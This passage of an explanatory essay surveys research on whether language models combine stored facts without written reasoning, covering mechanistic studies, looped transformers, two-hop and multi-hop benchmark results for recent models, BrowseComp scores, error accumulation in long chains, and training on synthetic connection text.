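The OI result conflicts with the EleutherAI study, in which models never answered a question correctly when they had not practiced its first fact. The EleutherAI models were smaller, but it isn't clear that this explains the difference.

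To explain the successes, Zhang and colleagues looked at layer 5, where the bridge entity had become clear and the second lookup was about to begin. They replaced the hidden state the model produced for "Tamsin's teacher" with the one it produced for Orrin in another context, such as "Bex's neighbour". Early in training, this swap usually ruined the answer, because the model represented Orrin differently in each context. Later the swap began to work, first with hidden states from practised facts, at about the time the model began to succeed on II, and then with those from unpractised facts, as OI improved. So the model can use an unpractised first fact once that fact leads to the same hidden state for Orrin as the practised ones do.

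The failures have a different explanation. When the model learns Orrin's birthplace as a single fact, the lower layers can do the whole lookup, and the upper layers receive "Velm" almost ready to output. Zhang and colleagues tested this by using a linear formula, which can only scale and add numbers, to predict the final hidden state from the one at layer 5. The prediction was much worse for two-hop questions than for single facts, where it was nearly perfect, which suggests that the later layers had little left to do for single facts.

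The linearity test is weak evidence by itself, since the processing of a two-hop question is bound to be less complete at layer 5. In a more convincing test, the researchers stopped the last token from drawing on the earlier token it needed, but only in layers 6 to 8. This had little effect on single facts but reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero. Two-hop questions therefore depend on computation in the upper layers that training on single facts does not teach.

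The researchers then provided that practice by feeding hidden states for the unpractised facts directly into layer 6, as if the first lookup had just finished, and training the upper layers to produce the answer. Accuracy on IO and OO rose substantially, although the model had still seen no two-hop questions about those facts. In effect, the training gave the upper layers the missing second copy. The idea that upper layers learn only to print an answer therefore seems to explain the storage problem rather than offer an alternative to it.

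### The bridge entity in the wrong form

Where a network stores facts cannot fully explain why they fail to combine. Balesni and colleagues forced every pair of facts into the right order within the network, and their models still performed no better than chance. They also point out that if order were the only problem, random placement should put about half of all pairs in the right order.

Another obstacle is that a network represents an entity in two ways. When "Orrin" appears in the prompt, the first layer receives a fixed list of numbers for that word, called its embedding. When the network computes that Tamsin's teacher is Orrin, it produces a hidden state from which it can predict the word "Orrin". Training on isolated facts does not require the embedding and the hidden state to be alike, so the network may be unable to use the hidden state to look up another fact about Orrin.

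In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) tested this by putting the hidden state that a small model produced for a bridge entity where the entity's name would normally go. The model completely failed to find the second fact for questions it had not practised. They then added training examples in which the model only repeated the name of each bridge entity. In the simplest dataset, this raised accuracy on two-hop questions to almost 100% without any two-hop training. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that such examples are necessary in a simplified network, because without them the hidden state and the representation of the name stay nearly unrelated.

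The remedy works less well than this suggests. Accuracy fell steadily as Lin and colleagues increased the number of first relations from one to nine, and their analysis indicates that the model had learned a shortcut, associating the first entity directly with the answer. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* reports that the same remedy did not help at all on a more complex dataset.

The best evidence that form matters comes from *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), because it first removed the storage problem. The researchers used a looped transformer, which runs the input through the same layers twice, so every fact is available for both lookups. They trained it on 5,000 facts about each of two separate groups of 500 entities, and gave it two-hop practice on the first group only. After the first pass through the layers, the model predicted the correct bridge entity with a probability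 of almost 1 for both groups. But its final accuracy on new two-hop questions was 71% for the first group and only 8% for the second.

For the second group, the hidden state had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 to the bridge entity's embedding (1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and 0 that they are unrelated). Without any further training, Fu and colleagues replaced the hidden state h with a mixture of itself and the embedding e of the word it predicted:

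h → (1 − α)h + αe

With α at 0.1, accuracy on the second group rose from 8% to 26%. With α at about 0.5, it was close to 100% for both groups. This works roughly like written reasoning, where the model writes the bridge entity's name and then reads it back as an ordinary word, except that it happens inside the network.

This mismatch probably affects large pretrained models less. Back-patching fixed many of their failures without converting the hidden states into words. Lin and colleagues suggest that pretraining already teaches models to copy and restate text, which partly aligns the two forms.

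### How many lookups fit in one forward pass

Each layer needs the output of the layer below it, so a forward pass runs a fixed number of steps in sequence. A network with L layers can chain at most L/m lookups if each lookup takes m layers. Making the network wider lets it do more at each step but does not add steps. Written reasoning avoids the limit because every new token starts another forward pass.

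Experiments give a better idea of the limit than the bound that Yao and colleagues proved, which is far too loose to be useful here. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained small models that repeat the same four layers. A model that ran them six times, for 24 layers in effect, learned chains of up to 13 hops, and one that ran them eight times, for 32 layers, learned up to 16. That is about two layers per hop, although these facts consisted of single symbols and were much simpler than facts in ordinary text.

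Real models seem to use more layers for each lookup and still have many left over. On questions that the 80-layer Llama 3 70B got right, *Hopping Too Late* found the bridge entity around layer 27 and the answer around layer 31. A shortage of layers therefore probably doesn't explain why a model this deep fails on two-hop questions, though it could matter for a chain of dozens of steps.

Models may also reach an answer without going through the steps in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, examined questions with up to four hops that Llama 3 8B and the older GPT-J had answered correctly. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer first appeared around layer 4, and the first bridge entity appeared around layer 6. They saw no such reversal on two-hop questions. They think the model recalls many associated facts at once and then selects among them. If so,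 the limit on serial steps does not apply to these answers. But this method probably depends on associations the model already has, so it is less useful for connections that nobody has written down.

### Running the same layers twice

If the upper layers can't access a fact stored in the lower ones, an obvious remedy is to use the same layers for both lookups. Zhang and colleagues did this by making the upper four layers of their network share weights with the lower four. Accuracy was 100% on II, 97% on OI, 97% on IO and 84% on OO, though elsewhere the paper reports about 80% on OI and about 60% on OO. Sharing weights also made the bridge entity's hidden state halfway through the network more like the one the first layer produces from the entity's name, raising their cosine similarity from about 0 to 0.81.

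The repair was less complete in other settings. On OO, a network with a more modern, Llama-style design reached 54%, and models trained on natural-language questions built from the Wikidata database reached 62 to 66%. A looped network with only four layers got about 10%.

Kohli and colleagues found that a four-layer network whose layers ran twice learned to combine some unpractised facts, while an ordinary eight-layer network, which does the same amount of computation with more weights, never did. More repetitions made learning faster, from about 7,000 passes through the training data with two repetitions to about 2,000 with four.

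Looping can also let a model follow longer chains than it saw in training. Kohli and colleagues trained a model on chains of up to 12 hops with eight repetitions, and it could handle 19 hops when they allowed it more repetitions during testing. Too many repetitions made the answers worse, a problem researchers call overthinking.

Plain looping worked here, but Fu and colleagues got only 8% from it, a difference they attribute to their harder test. Kohli and colleagues left 5% of the facts unpractised, scattered among entities with many practised facts. The second group in Fu and colleagues' experiment had no practised facts at all, which seems a better model of an obscure subject that writers rarely connect to anything else.

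Fu and colleagues built their correction into a new design, also called DiscoLoop. Between runs, it adds a blend of word embeddings to the hidden state, weighting each word by how strongly the network currently predicts it. The design reached nearly 100% accuracy on both groups of entities, and around 95% on the unpractised group when the researchers wrote the facts as English sentences.

They also trained a 440-million-parameter version on 20 billion tokens of web and mathematical text. It averaged 50.5% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for a plain looped model. The gain is small, and those benchmarks do not separately measure the ability to combine stored facts. Looping may also be fragile under ordinary training, as the decline in Zhang and Chen's looped network suggests.

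### Architecture or training data

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, a change to the training data overcame this failure in an ordinary eight-layer network without altering its design, so the architecture is not the only cause. The researchers presented every fact a second time with a placeholder token in front, which moved the fact to the position it would occupy as a second hop. The network then learned to answer two-hop questions about facts that had never appeared in its two-hop training. This worked only if the training data still included two-hop questions about other facts, and those facts also appeared in the new format. The researchers think the shared format lets the network process both sets of facts the same way, but they did not establish this.

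Both the network's architecture and its training data contribute to the failure. Kohli and colleagues trained looped and ordinary networks on the same facts and questions, and only the looped ones learned to combine facts they had not practised combining. An ordinary transformer needs a second, usable copy of a fact in its upper layers, and the training data determine whether it makes one. A looped network does not need this copy, but it must still be able to read its own intermediate result.

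On this account, a larger model has room for more second copies, but size alone does not cause training to create them. Wang and colleagues found that larger versions of their network learned in fewer steps but still failed on unpractised facts. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* reports a similar pattern in LLaMA 2 models. Between 7 and 70 billion parameters, signs of the first lookup became clearly stronger, but signs of the second hardly changed. Both results date from 2024, and a newer model trained on more varied text could have many more of the copies it needs.

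## How well leading models combine facts without writing out steps

Most of the experiments so far used small models or invented facts, so they may be weak evidence about a commercial model trained on millions of documents that mention the same real people and places. When such a model answers a two-hop question correctly, it is hard to rule out that it used a shortcut instead of combining the two facts.

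### Screening out shortcuts

A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may answer "the United States" without working out the year, 1984, because it has often seen her name near that country's name. In November 2024 Sohee Yang and colleagues tried to remove all such questions from their shortcut-free test. They searched billions of documents in public collections of training text and discarded any question whose starting entity (here, Johansson) and answer appeared in the same document.

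The search could not cover the private text used to train commercial models. In the text it did cover, it would catch any document that stated both facts, because such a document must contain both the starting entity and the answer. The two facts behind each remaining question had therefore probably never appeared in the same document. According to the first premise, models cannot combine such facts.

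Yang and colleagues scored each model only on questions for which it could recall both single facts. Without written reasoning, the best models of the time answered about 80% of questions correctly when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. These scores are outdated, but the gap between them is still informative. The models also represented the bridge entity internally more often on the kinds of question they did well on. They may have had more practice with countries in training, because writers refer to countries indirectly far more often than they refer to 1984 as the year a particular actress was born.

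### Chains of unrelated facts

In January 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote questions that chain facts so unrelated that hardly anyone would have had a reason to write them down together. He did this instead of searching for documents that might contain a shortcut. One of his questions is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.

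Most of the questions start from a fact whose answer is a number, such as an age at death or a state's seats in the House of Representatives. That number then identifies the element with that atomic number, the US state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of a prize in a particular year. A third hop might be to the state's flower or the winner's year of birth. The bridge is therefore usually a number, much like the years that the models of 2024 had failed on.

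Greenblatt gave each type of question many possible answers, so that a model that always guessed the most likely one would score below 5%. He also left out descriptions that work almost as names, such as "17th US president". A model probably treats that phrase as another way of writing "Andrew Johnson", which would turn a two-hop question into a one-hop question. He checked whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could recall the individual facts, and it got 99.7% of them right.

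GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 got 31% of the two-hop and 7% of the three-hop questions right, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Newer models did not always score higher, as Opus 4 beat the newer Opus 4.5.

The Gemini scores are somewhat uncertain because Google does not let users switch off that model's reasoning. To try to prevent reasoning, Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply himself and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. The model might still have reasoned in text that the software did not return, but he put the chance that this had seriously inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%. He had limited replies to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and the model did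 no better than chance on four-hop questions, where writing out the steps should have helped.

Using better-known facts also seemed to help, though not for every model. On a subset of questions with more familiar facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually good at recalling prize winners, whom the easier subset left out.

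He also tried putting the facts in the prompt, as tables that listed every possible answer for each hop. When he repeated the question and the tables several times, Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly and got four-hop questions right more than 75% of the time. The largest models that Allen-Zhu trained from scratch got only about half of the two-hop questions right with the facts in the prompt. Allen-Zhu expected three hops to need even larger training runs, and the results for Opus 4.5 are consistent with that. They also suggest that a leading model mainly struggles to recall one stored fact after another, since it can follow a chain of the same length when it only has to match entries in a table.

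### Leo Gao's forecast

In January 2023 Leo Gao, another AI researcher, predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. Gao turned the prediction into questions on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. One was whether, by 2026, a model could add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. A harder one involved naming the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

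Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered the easier question correctly in all 128 of Greenblatt's attempts. Gemini answered the harder one correctly 80% of the time with the best prompt, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 got it wrong every time. Greenblatt concluded that the forecast had failed and that both bets should resolve to yes. The original terms may not have allowed the worked examples he put in Gemini's prompts. In September 2026, one of Gao's markets was still open, at 68%.

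Success on a single famous question is weak evidence, so Greenblatt wrote many more questions of both kinds. Opus 4.5 got 86% of the sums right and Gemini 3 Pro got 89%. When the question asked for the element with that atomic number, their scores dropped to 7% and 36%.

The drop fits what Wang and colleagues found in small models, which could compare facts more easily than chain them. A network can look up both numbers in a sum at the same time, but it must finish the sum before it can look up the element. Greenblatt also found that models were better at adding several facts than at following a chain with the same number of hops, though he had expected a larger difference.

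### Why meaningless tokens help

For his headline scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4, Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. These numbers served as filler tokens, which is text that carries no information about the answer. Without them, Gemini's accuracy fell from 60% to 46% on two-hop questions and from 34% to 18% on three-hop questions, and Opus 4's two-hop accuracy fell from 31% to 17%. Repeating the question several times worked about as well as adding the numbers.

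Filler tokens help because their hidden states can store the results of lookups, which the final token can then read through attention. This lets the network do more work in parallel but, unlike written reasoning, does not add sequential steps, because the filler is fixed in advance and cannot carry a result back to the first layer.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied what happens in those extra states in two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On questions such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. On sums of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, Kimi's accuracy rose from 27% to about 36%, but DeepSeek's rose only from 21% to 24%. Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect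 if the models use the extra tokens to work on the question.

To see what the network was doing, they converted the hidden states above the filler into the words the model would have predicted from them. In the sums, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second appeared later, and the total appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the total was missing, so the model had recalled both facts and failed to combine them. These were failures of arithmetic, though, and the cause may be different when a model has to use one fact to find another.

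They also checked that the answer depends on these states. In problems that added a given number to one recalled fact, they replaced the states at the 100 filler dots with states from a second problem that used a different fact. The second problem's answer typically rose from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of possible replies, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer.

The ability seems fairly new, since Brauer and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which filler gave commercial models no benefit. It is not universal either. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 leading models on arithmetic and on counting variables in code. It found gains of up to 13 percentage points, which depended heavily on the model, the task and the kind of filler.

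### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Later that month, Rohan Subramani compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 new questions. Each model gave 540 answers, with at least 20 for every question. Subramani instructed both models to give the answer as their first token, and OpenAI's software reported no hidden reasoning in any run. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

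One question asks for the most famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra was right every time and Sol was never right. When Subramani instead described sake as the national drink of the country with a red disc on its flag, Astra was still right every time and Sol was right 5% of the time.

A second group of questions gives a better idea of where Astra's ability runs out. The shortest asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, and identifies the inventor as the one who gave Belgrade's airport its name. Astra always got this right, and Sol did so 30% of the time. Subramani then lengthened the chain one link at a time:

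- With Belgrade described as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol 0%.
- With the Danube described as the longest river through the city of Ulm, Astra scored 62% and Sol 4%.
- With Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra scored 20% and Sol 0%.

Most surnames have between four and ten letters, which leaves only about seven likely elements, so 20% may be little better than guessing. Both models also failed every time they were asked to decode a short enciphered message using one worked example.

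Subramani's rough impression is that Astra can handle four to five hops even when some of the facts are fairly rare, while Sol could handle two to three. Subramani wrote the questions by hand, did not screen them for shortcuts as Yang and colleagues had, and warned that the hop counts on the charts might be off by one. The models may also have skipped a step in some of the questions they got right. When earlier tests showed a sudden improvement, Subramani suspected that Astra had simply memorised the answers, but the new questions make that unlikely. Subramani guessed that people who knew the facts would need less than two minutes to answer even the questions that were difficult for Astra.

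*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports similar results from a larger set of tests, covering 37 kinds of task done without written reasoning ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). On a task called "n-hop lookup", with chains of up to ten hops, Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly, while GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. The task may supply the facts in the prompt, as Greenblatt's tables did, so this result does not show that Astra can chain ten facts from memory. Astra was still weak at some puzzles that take many dependent steps, and solved only 31% of the sudokus.

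### Whether looping explains the improvement

Just before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra is a looped transformer, the design that let small models use the same stored fact in either hop. According to Fortune (2026), several OpenAI researchers criticised the report for causing needless alarm and said the company had limited how far it used the technique. Their reply comes close to confirming that Astra uses some looping. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, does not describe the architecture.

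The most specific statement came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the number of steps the network performs in sequence, so 32 layers run twice count the same as 64 layers run once. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses from this figure that Astra runs its layers three or four times.

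If Pachocki is right, extra depth is a poor explanation for Astra's results. GPT-4 correctly answered fewer than one in ten of Greenblatt's two-hop questions, and it isn't clear that doubling its depth would let it follow four or five hops. Subramani therefore suspects that the looping itself explains the results, partly because the hidden state a network carries into its next run can hold much more information than a single written word.

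Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, thinks it highly likely that Astra loops, but warns against treating looping as the established cause of its abilities. OpenAI has not officially confirmed the design, and Pachocki's statement would also fit an ordinary network with up to twice as many layers. Raschka thinks better training data and methods account for most of Astra's overall improvement. He cites a September 2026 study in which looped models needed roughly 7 to 18% less computation than ordinary ones to predict text equally accurately, a useful but not transformative saving.

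That study measured prediction in general, and looping could matter more for chains of facts than for ordinary text, as Zhang and colleagues' results with small models suggest. But two-hop accuracy had already risen about sixfold between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, months before the reports about Astra. Separating the two explanations would require training the same large model on the same data with and without looping, and nobody outside OpenAI can do that for Astra.

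### The trend and its limits

| Model | Tested by | Two-hop accuracy | Three-hop accuracy | Longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Greenblatt | 10% | 4% | At or near chance on four hops |
| Claude Opus 4 | Greenblatt | 31% | 7% | At or near chance on four hops |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Greenblatt | 60% | 34% | At or near chance on four hops |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Subramani | | | Limit of about two to three hops |
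| GPT-6 Astra | Subramani | | | Limit of about four to five hops |

The upper and lower parts of the table use different questions, so the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Astra is uncertain. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the models released since, such as Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. But the trend is clear enough to reject the strict form of the first premise for leading models as well as small ones. Leading models often combine facts that almost certainly never appeared in the same document, and they do so much more often than they did in 2023.

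These tests don't refute the weaker version of the premise. Atomic numbers, prize winners and the order in which states joined the union are among the best-documented facts, and writers use them in many different ways. Even the rarer facts in Subramani's questions, such as the name of Belgrade's airport, appear on many web pages. None of the tests used a result that appears in only one obscure article, the case where experiments on small models give most reason to expect failure.

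Making several hops at once matters even for a model that can write out its steps. Allen-Zhu points out that a model that can make two hops within each written step can in principle reason twice as deep, in the same number of steps, as a model that makes one.

But all these questions specify which facts to combine and how. The one about Tesla specifies whose life to recall, which number to take from it and what to do with that number. A scientist looking for an unknown connection has no such instructions. Someone first has to decide, out of everything known about Tesla and the elements, that two particular facts are worth combining. Greenblatt or Subramani always made that choice in these tests, so the tests don't measure whether a model could make it.

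## What written reasoning, search tools and new training text restore

Greenblatt and Subramani had to stop their models from writing anything before the answer, which people rarely have a reason to do outside such tests. The third premise in the case against discovery is that written reasoning, search and new training text do not make up for weak latent composition. The evidence is now strongly against this premise for questions that somebody asks.

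### Why a written word can start a new lookup

When a model writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" before it answers, the next forward pass starts at the first layer with Lennon's name already in the text. This avoids each of the obstacles researchers have found inside the network. The model doesn't need a second copy of the fact about Lennon's wife in its upper layers, and it reads his name as an ordinary word instead of relying on its own hidden state. The chain of reasoning can also be longer than one pass allows, because a 32-layer network that writes ten tokens goes through 320 layers in sequence, with each token carrying a result from the top layer back to the bottom.

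Balesni and colleagues give another reason, based on how models are trained. A model learns to predict every token, so training on a text that spells out both steps rewards it for getting each one right. If the text contains only the final answer, training rewards that answer no matter how the model reached it, including by memorization.

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, by Ofir Press and colleagues (2022), defined the compositionality gap as the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it knows both facts needed to answer them. It found that the gap did not shrink as OpenAI's GPT-3 models grew, because larger models improved faster at recalling single facts than at combining them.

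"Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models" proposes a remedy called self-ask prompting. Worked examples in the prompt show the model how to write a follow-up question, such as who performed "Imagine", answer it, and continue until it can answer the original question. Since each follow-up is an ordinary question, a program can also send it to a search engine and insert the result as the answer.

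Developers have since trained models to do this without needing examples. These reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer. Balesni and colleagues found that leading models answered two-hop questions about real people and places better with written reasoning than without it, though the difference may be shrinking as models grow.

A rough calculation suggests how much writing can help. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled 99.7% of Greenblatt's single facts, so it should recall two in a row about 99.4% of the time. The best two-hop accuracy he measured without written reasoning was 60%, for Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models may need to write less. According to OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can solve problems with fewer written steps, as one would expect if it can make several hops between one written word and the next.

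### Facts the model never stored

Written reasoning does not help much when the model never learned the facts. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Zitong Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about 265 obscure articles and short books. Without the text, Llama 3 8B answered 39.5% correctly, even though it could write out its reasoning, and GPT-4 answered 51.3%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. With the relevant article in the prompt, GPT-4 answered 86.1%.

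Llama's accuracy rose to 60.4% when it instead received passages that a search system picked from the whole collection. These included passages from the right article for 99.6% of the questions, so most of the remaining errors must have come from which passages the system picked within the article or how Llama used them.

Search can also put two facts from separate documents into the same prompt, where leading models combine them far more reliably. Opus 4.5 followed three-hop chains perfectly when Greenblatt supplied the facts in tables and repeated them. Prompts can now hold a million tokens, or about 200 articles of the average length in Zitong Yang's collection. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding particular passages in prompts of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two hundred articles is plenty for most questions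 but a tiny part of the literature in most sciences, so something still has to select them.

### Answers spread over several web pages

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether an agent can find information that is hard to locate on the web. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote its 1,266 questions to have short, easily verified answers, and checked that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could not solve them. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes BrowseComp as a test of compositional reasoning because an agent has to combine fragments of evidence from several websites.

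Models now answer about nine in ten of these questions correctly. The scores below come from the developers' own reports and from a public list kept by Steel.dev, a company that provides web browsers for AI agents.

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, four agents in parallel | 92.2% |
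| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with public weights | 91.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, team of ten agents | 93.6% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| September 2026 | AREX-2, with 27 billion parameters | 84.0% |

An outside test by OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, gave a similar result in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 89.0% with a limit of 25 search turns.

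Astra and Sol score only 1.1 percentage points apart, although Astra did far better in Subramani's tests without written reasoning. This suggests that being better at combining facts without writing adds little once a model can write and search. The comparison is not decisive, because scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a difference. AREX-2's result suggests the same conclusion, since it is a small model by current standards and outscores GPT-5.2 Pro.

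An agent can also score well by finding a leaked copy of the answers on the web. Anthropic searches its results for such cases, and the known ones have made little difference to the scores. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found three more in the best single-agent run and lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It found eleven in the multi-agent run, but when it blocked the leaked pages and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right. These checks would not detect answers that a model had memorized in training.

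A high score also does not show that an agent combined facts in every case, because a lucky search may find one page that contains them all. But BrowseComp is good evidence that agents can answer difficult questions whose facts are scattered, if the question describes what to look for.

### How errors accumulate over many steps

Long chains of written steps have a weakness of their own, since any step can go wrong. Suppose that each step is correct with probability p, that errors are independent, and that a single error spoils the answer. A chain of k steps then succeeds with probability

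pᵏ.

At 95% accuracy per step, all five steps in a chain succeed 77% of the time, and all fifty steps in a longer chain succeed 8% of the time. At 99% accuracy, those rates rise to 95% and 61%. A small difference in accuracy per step therefore has little effect on a two-hop question but a large one on a long investigation.

Checking changes this. Suppose that the model checks each step before going on, that the check always accepts a correct step, and that it catches a wrong one with probability c. The model redoes any step that fails the check until one passes. The probability that an accepted step is correct is then

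q = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)),

and the chain succeeds with probability qᵏ.

| Accuracy per step | Steps | No checking | Check catches half of errors | Check catches 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 77% | 88% | 97% |
| 95% | 50 | 8% | 27% | 77% |
| 99% | 5 | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| 99% | 50 | 61% | 78% | 95% |

If a check catches 90% of errors and the model retries the steps that fail it, fifty steps at 95% accuracy succeed about as often as five unchecked ones. The model needs an average of only 1.05 attempts per step, plus the work of checking.

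Checking only the final answer requires many more attempts. If an unchecked chain succeeds 8% of the time and the final check is perfect, the model needs 29 attempts for a 90% chance that at least one is right. At a 61% success rate, it needs three. This kind of checking works for BrowseComp, whose answers are easy to verify, but not for many scientific claims, which may take a laboratory and several months to verify.

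The formula is too pessimistic about some tasks. According to Steel.dev, AREX-2 may take up to 1,500 turns on a question. If a run took 300 turns and every one had to be right, an 84% success rate would require 99.94% accuracy per turn, which seems implausible for a model of its size. Most mistakes in a search probably only waste time, because the agent can abandon a useless page and try another.

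But the calculation overstates how much retrying helps when the same error recurs. A model that has stored the wrong birthplace for someone will probably write the wrong city each time. Checking the city against its own memory will not help, but looking it up might.

The results for teams of agents suggest that such repeated failures are common. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that a team of ten agents scored 3.1 percentage points more than the best single agent, which implies a single-agent score of 90.5%. (This differs slightly from the 90.8% in the table because Anthropic ran the comparison on a pre-release configuration.) If each agent had an independent 90.5% chance on every question and the team could recognise a correct answer, it would answer almost every question correctly. The team still missed 6.4% of them. The comparison is rough because the agents shared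 their work instead of making ten separate attempts, but the model probably fails many of the remaining questions every time. Some may also have faulty reference answers.

Developers have begun to build systems around checking. MiroMind's MiroThinker-H1 checks individual steps of its work as well as the whole, and it scored 88.2% on BrowseComp in March 2026. We can't tell from the score alone how much the checking helped, because the system's underlying model also differs from those of other systems.

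### Training on connections that a model has written

An agent has to search again for each new question. The alternative is to change what the agent's model has stored by training it on text in which a model has written out connections between facts.

*Synthetic continued pretraining* introduced a method of this kind, called EntiGraph, to teach a model facts that appear in only one or two documents. Ordinary training works worst on such facts. According to the paper, a model may need to see a fact in hundreds or thousands of different forms before it learns it.

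EntiGraph prompts a language model to list the important people, places and concepts in a document, then to write about how pairs and triplets from that list are related in the document. GPT-4 produced 455 million tokens of new text from the 265 articles and books, which total about 1.3 million tokens. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on this new text and tested it without access to the originals.

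Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, about 80% of the improvement that the search system had given. Training and search together reached 62.6%. Training on the original articles alone made the model worse. Training on many paraphrases of the articles worked much less well than EntiGraph. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later account of the method, also reports that extra paraphrases quickly become less useful. This fits the finding that thirty paraphrases did not help with Russ and Hay.

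The researchers' explanation describes a problem close to latent composition. A document may mention A with B in one sentence and B with C in another. Training on the document teaches the model those two relations, but not the one between A and C. EntiGraph can write down that missing relation.

They turned this idea into a simple mathematical model. It contains V entities, and the source text states the relation from one entity to another with probability λ/V, so each entity has about λ stated relations leading from it. At every step, the procedure picks two entities at random and looks for a path of stated relations from the first to the second. If it finds one, it adds direct relations from the first entity to every entity along that path; otherwise, it adds nothing. They assume that the language model memorizes the listed relations and infers nothing further. This assumption is more pessimistic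 than the experiments with real models justify.

However long the procedure runs, it can add a relation only where a path already exists. In a very large collection, the share of pairs with such a path approaches

(1 − ρ)²,

where ρ is the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of ρ = exp(λ(ρ − 1)). With an average of three stated relations per entity, about 88% of pairs can eventually be connected. With two the share is 63%, and with 1.2 it is only 10%. In this model, then, a sparsely described subject gains much less than a well-described one. The researchers call the limit the "deductive closure" of the source text, meaning everything that follows from it. The text can rearrange knowledge, but it cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made.

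A path also doesn't guarantee a useful connection. If a drug affects a hormone and the hormone affects a disease, the drug may still have no effect on the disease, because its effect on the hormone could be too small or occur in a different tissue. In the mathematical model, the connection still counts as known.

The formula fits the measured growth in accuracy well, but this supports the explanation only indirectly. The test used ordinary reading-comprehension questions and let Llama write out its reasoning, so it did not measure latent composition. EntiGraph may have helped mainly by stating each fact in more varied ways. Karmim and colleagues' experiment with 100,000 invented people also gives reason for caution, because text that stated combined facts about half of the people did not improve results for the other half.

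EntiGraph also connects entities only within a single document. The researchers give one example of the trained model making a comparison across documents. It contrasted a journalist's commentary on American dentistry with his commentary on the film *Fight Club*, and no generated text had covered both articles. But the request named both subjects, and the researchers call the example artificial.

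Extending the method to a whole collection would take much more computation. If each of the 265 articles contained 20 important entities, there would be about 50,000 pairs within articles but 14 million across the collection. Shi's altered training objective may need less computation, because it more than doubled two-hop accuracy without any text that stated the combined facts. However, it was tested only on questions that specified which facts to use.

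### Where the first fact comes from

A model reasoning in writing can combine only facts it has recalled or read. A BrowseComp question gives the agent clues that it can search for and use to test a possible answer, and a request to check a proposed connection names the two things it would connect.

When nobody has proposed a connection, the model has no such guidance. It could read everything about a blood-pressure drug and reason correctly for hours without considering the skin disease that the drug might relieve. A search engine could find papers on the disease, but the model would first need a reason to search for that disease rather than thousands of others.

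## Literature-based discovery and the problem of choosing which facts to combine

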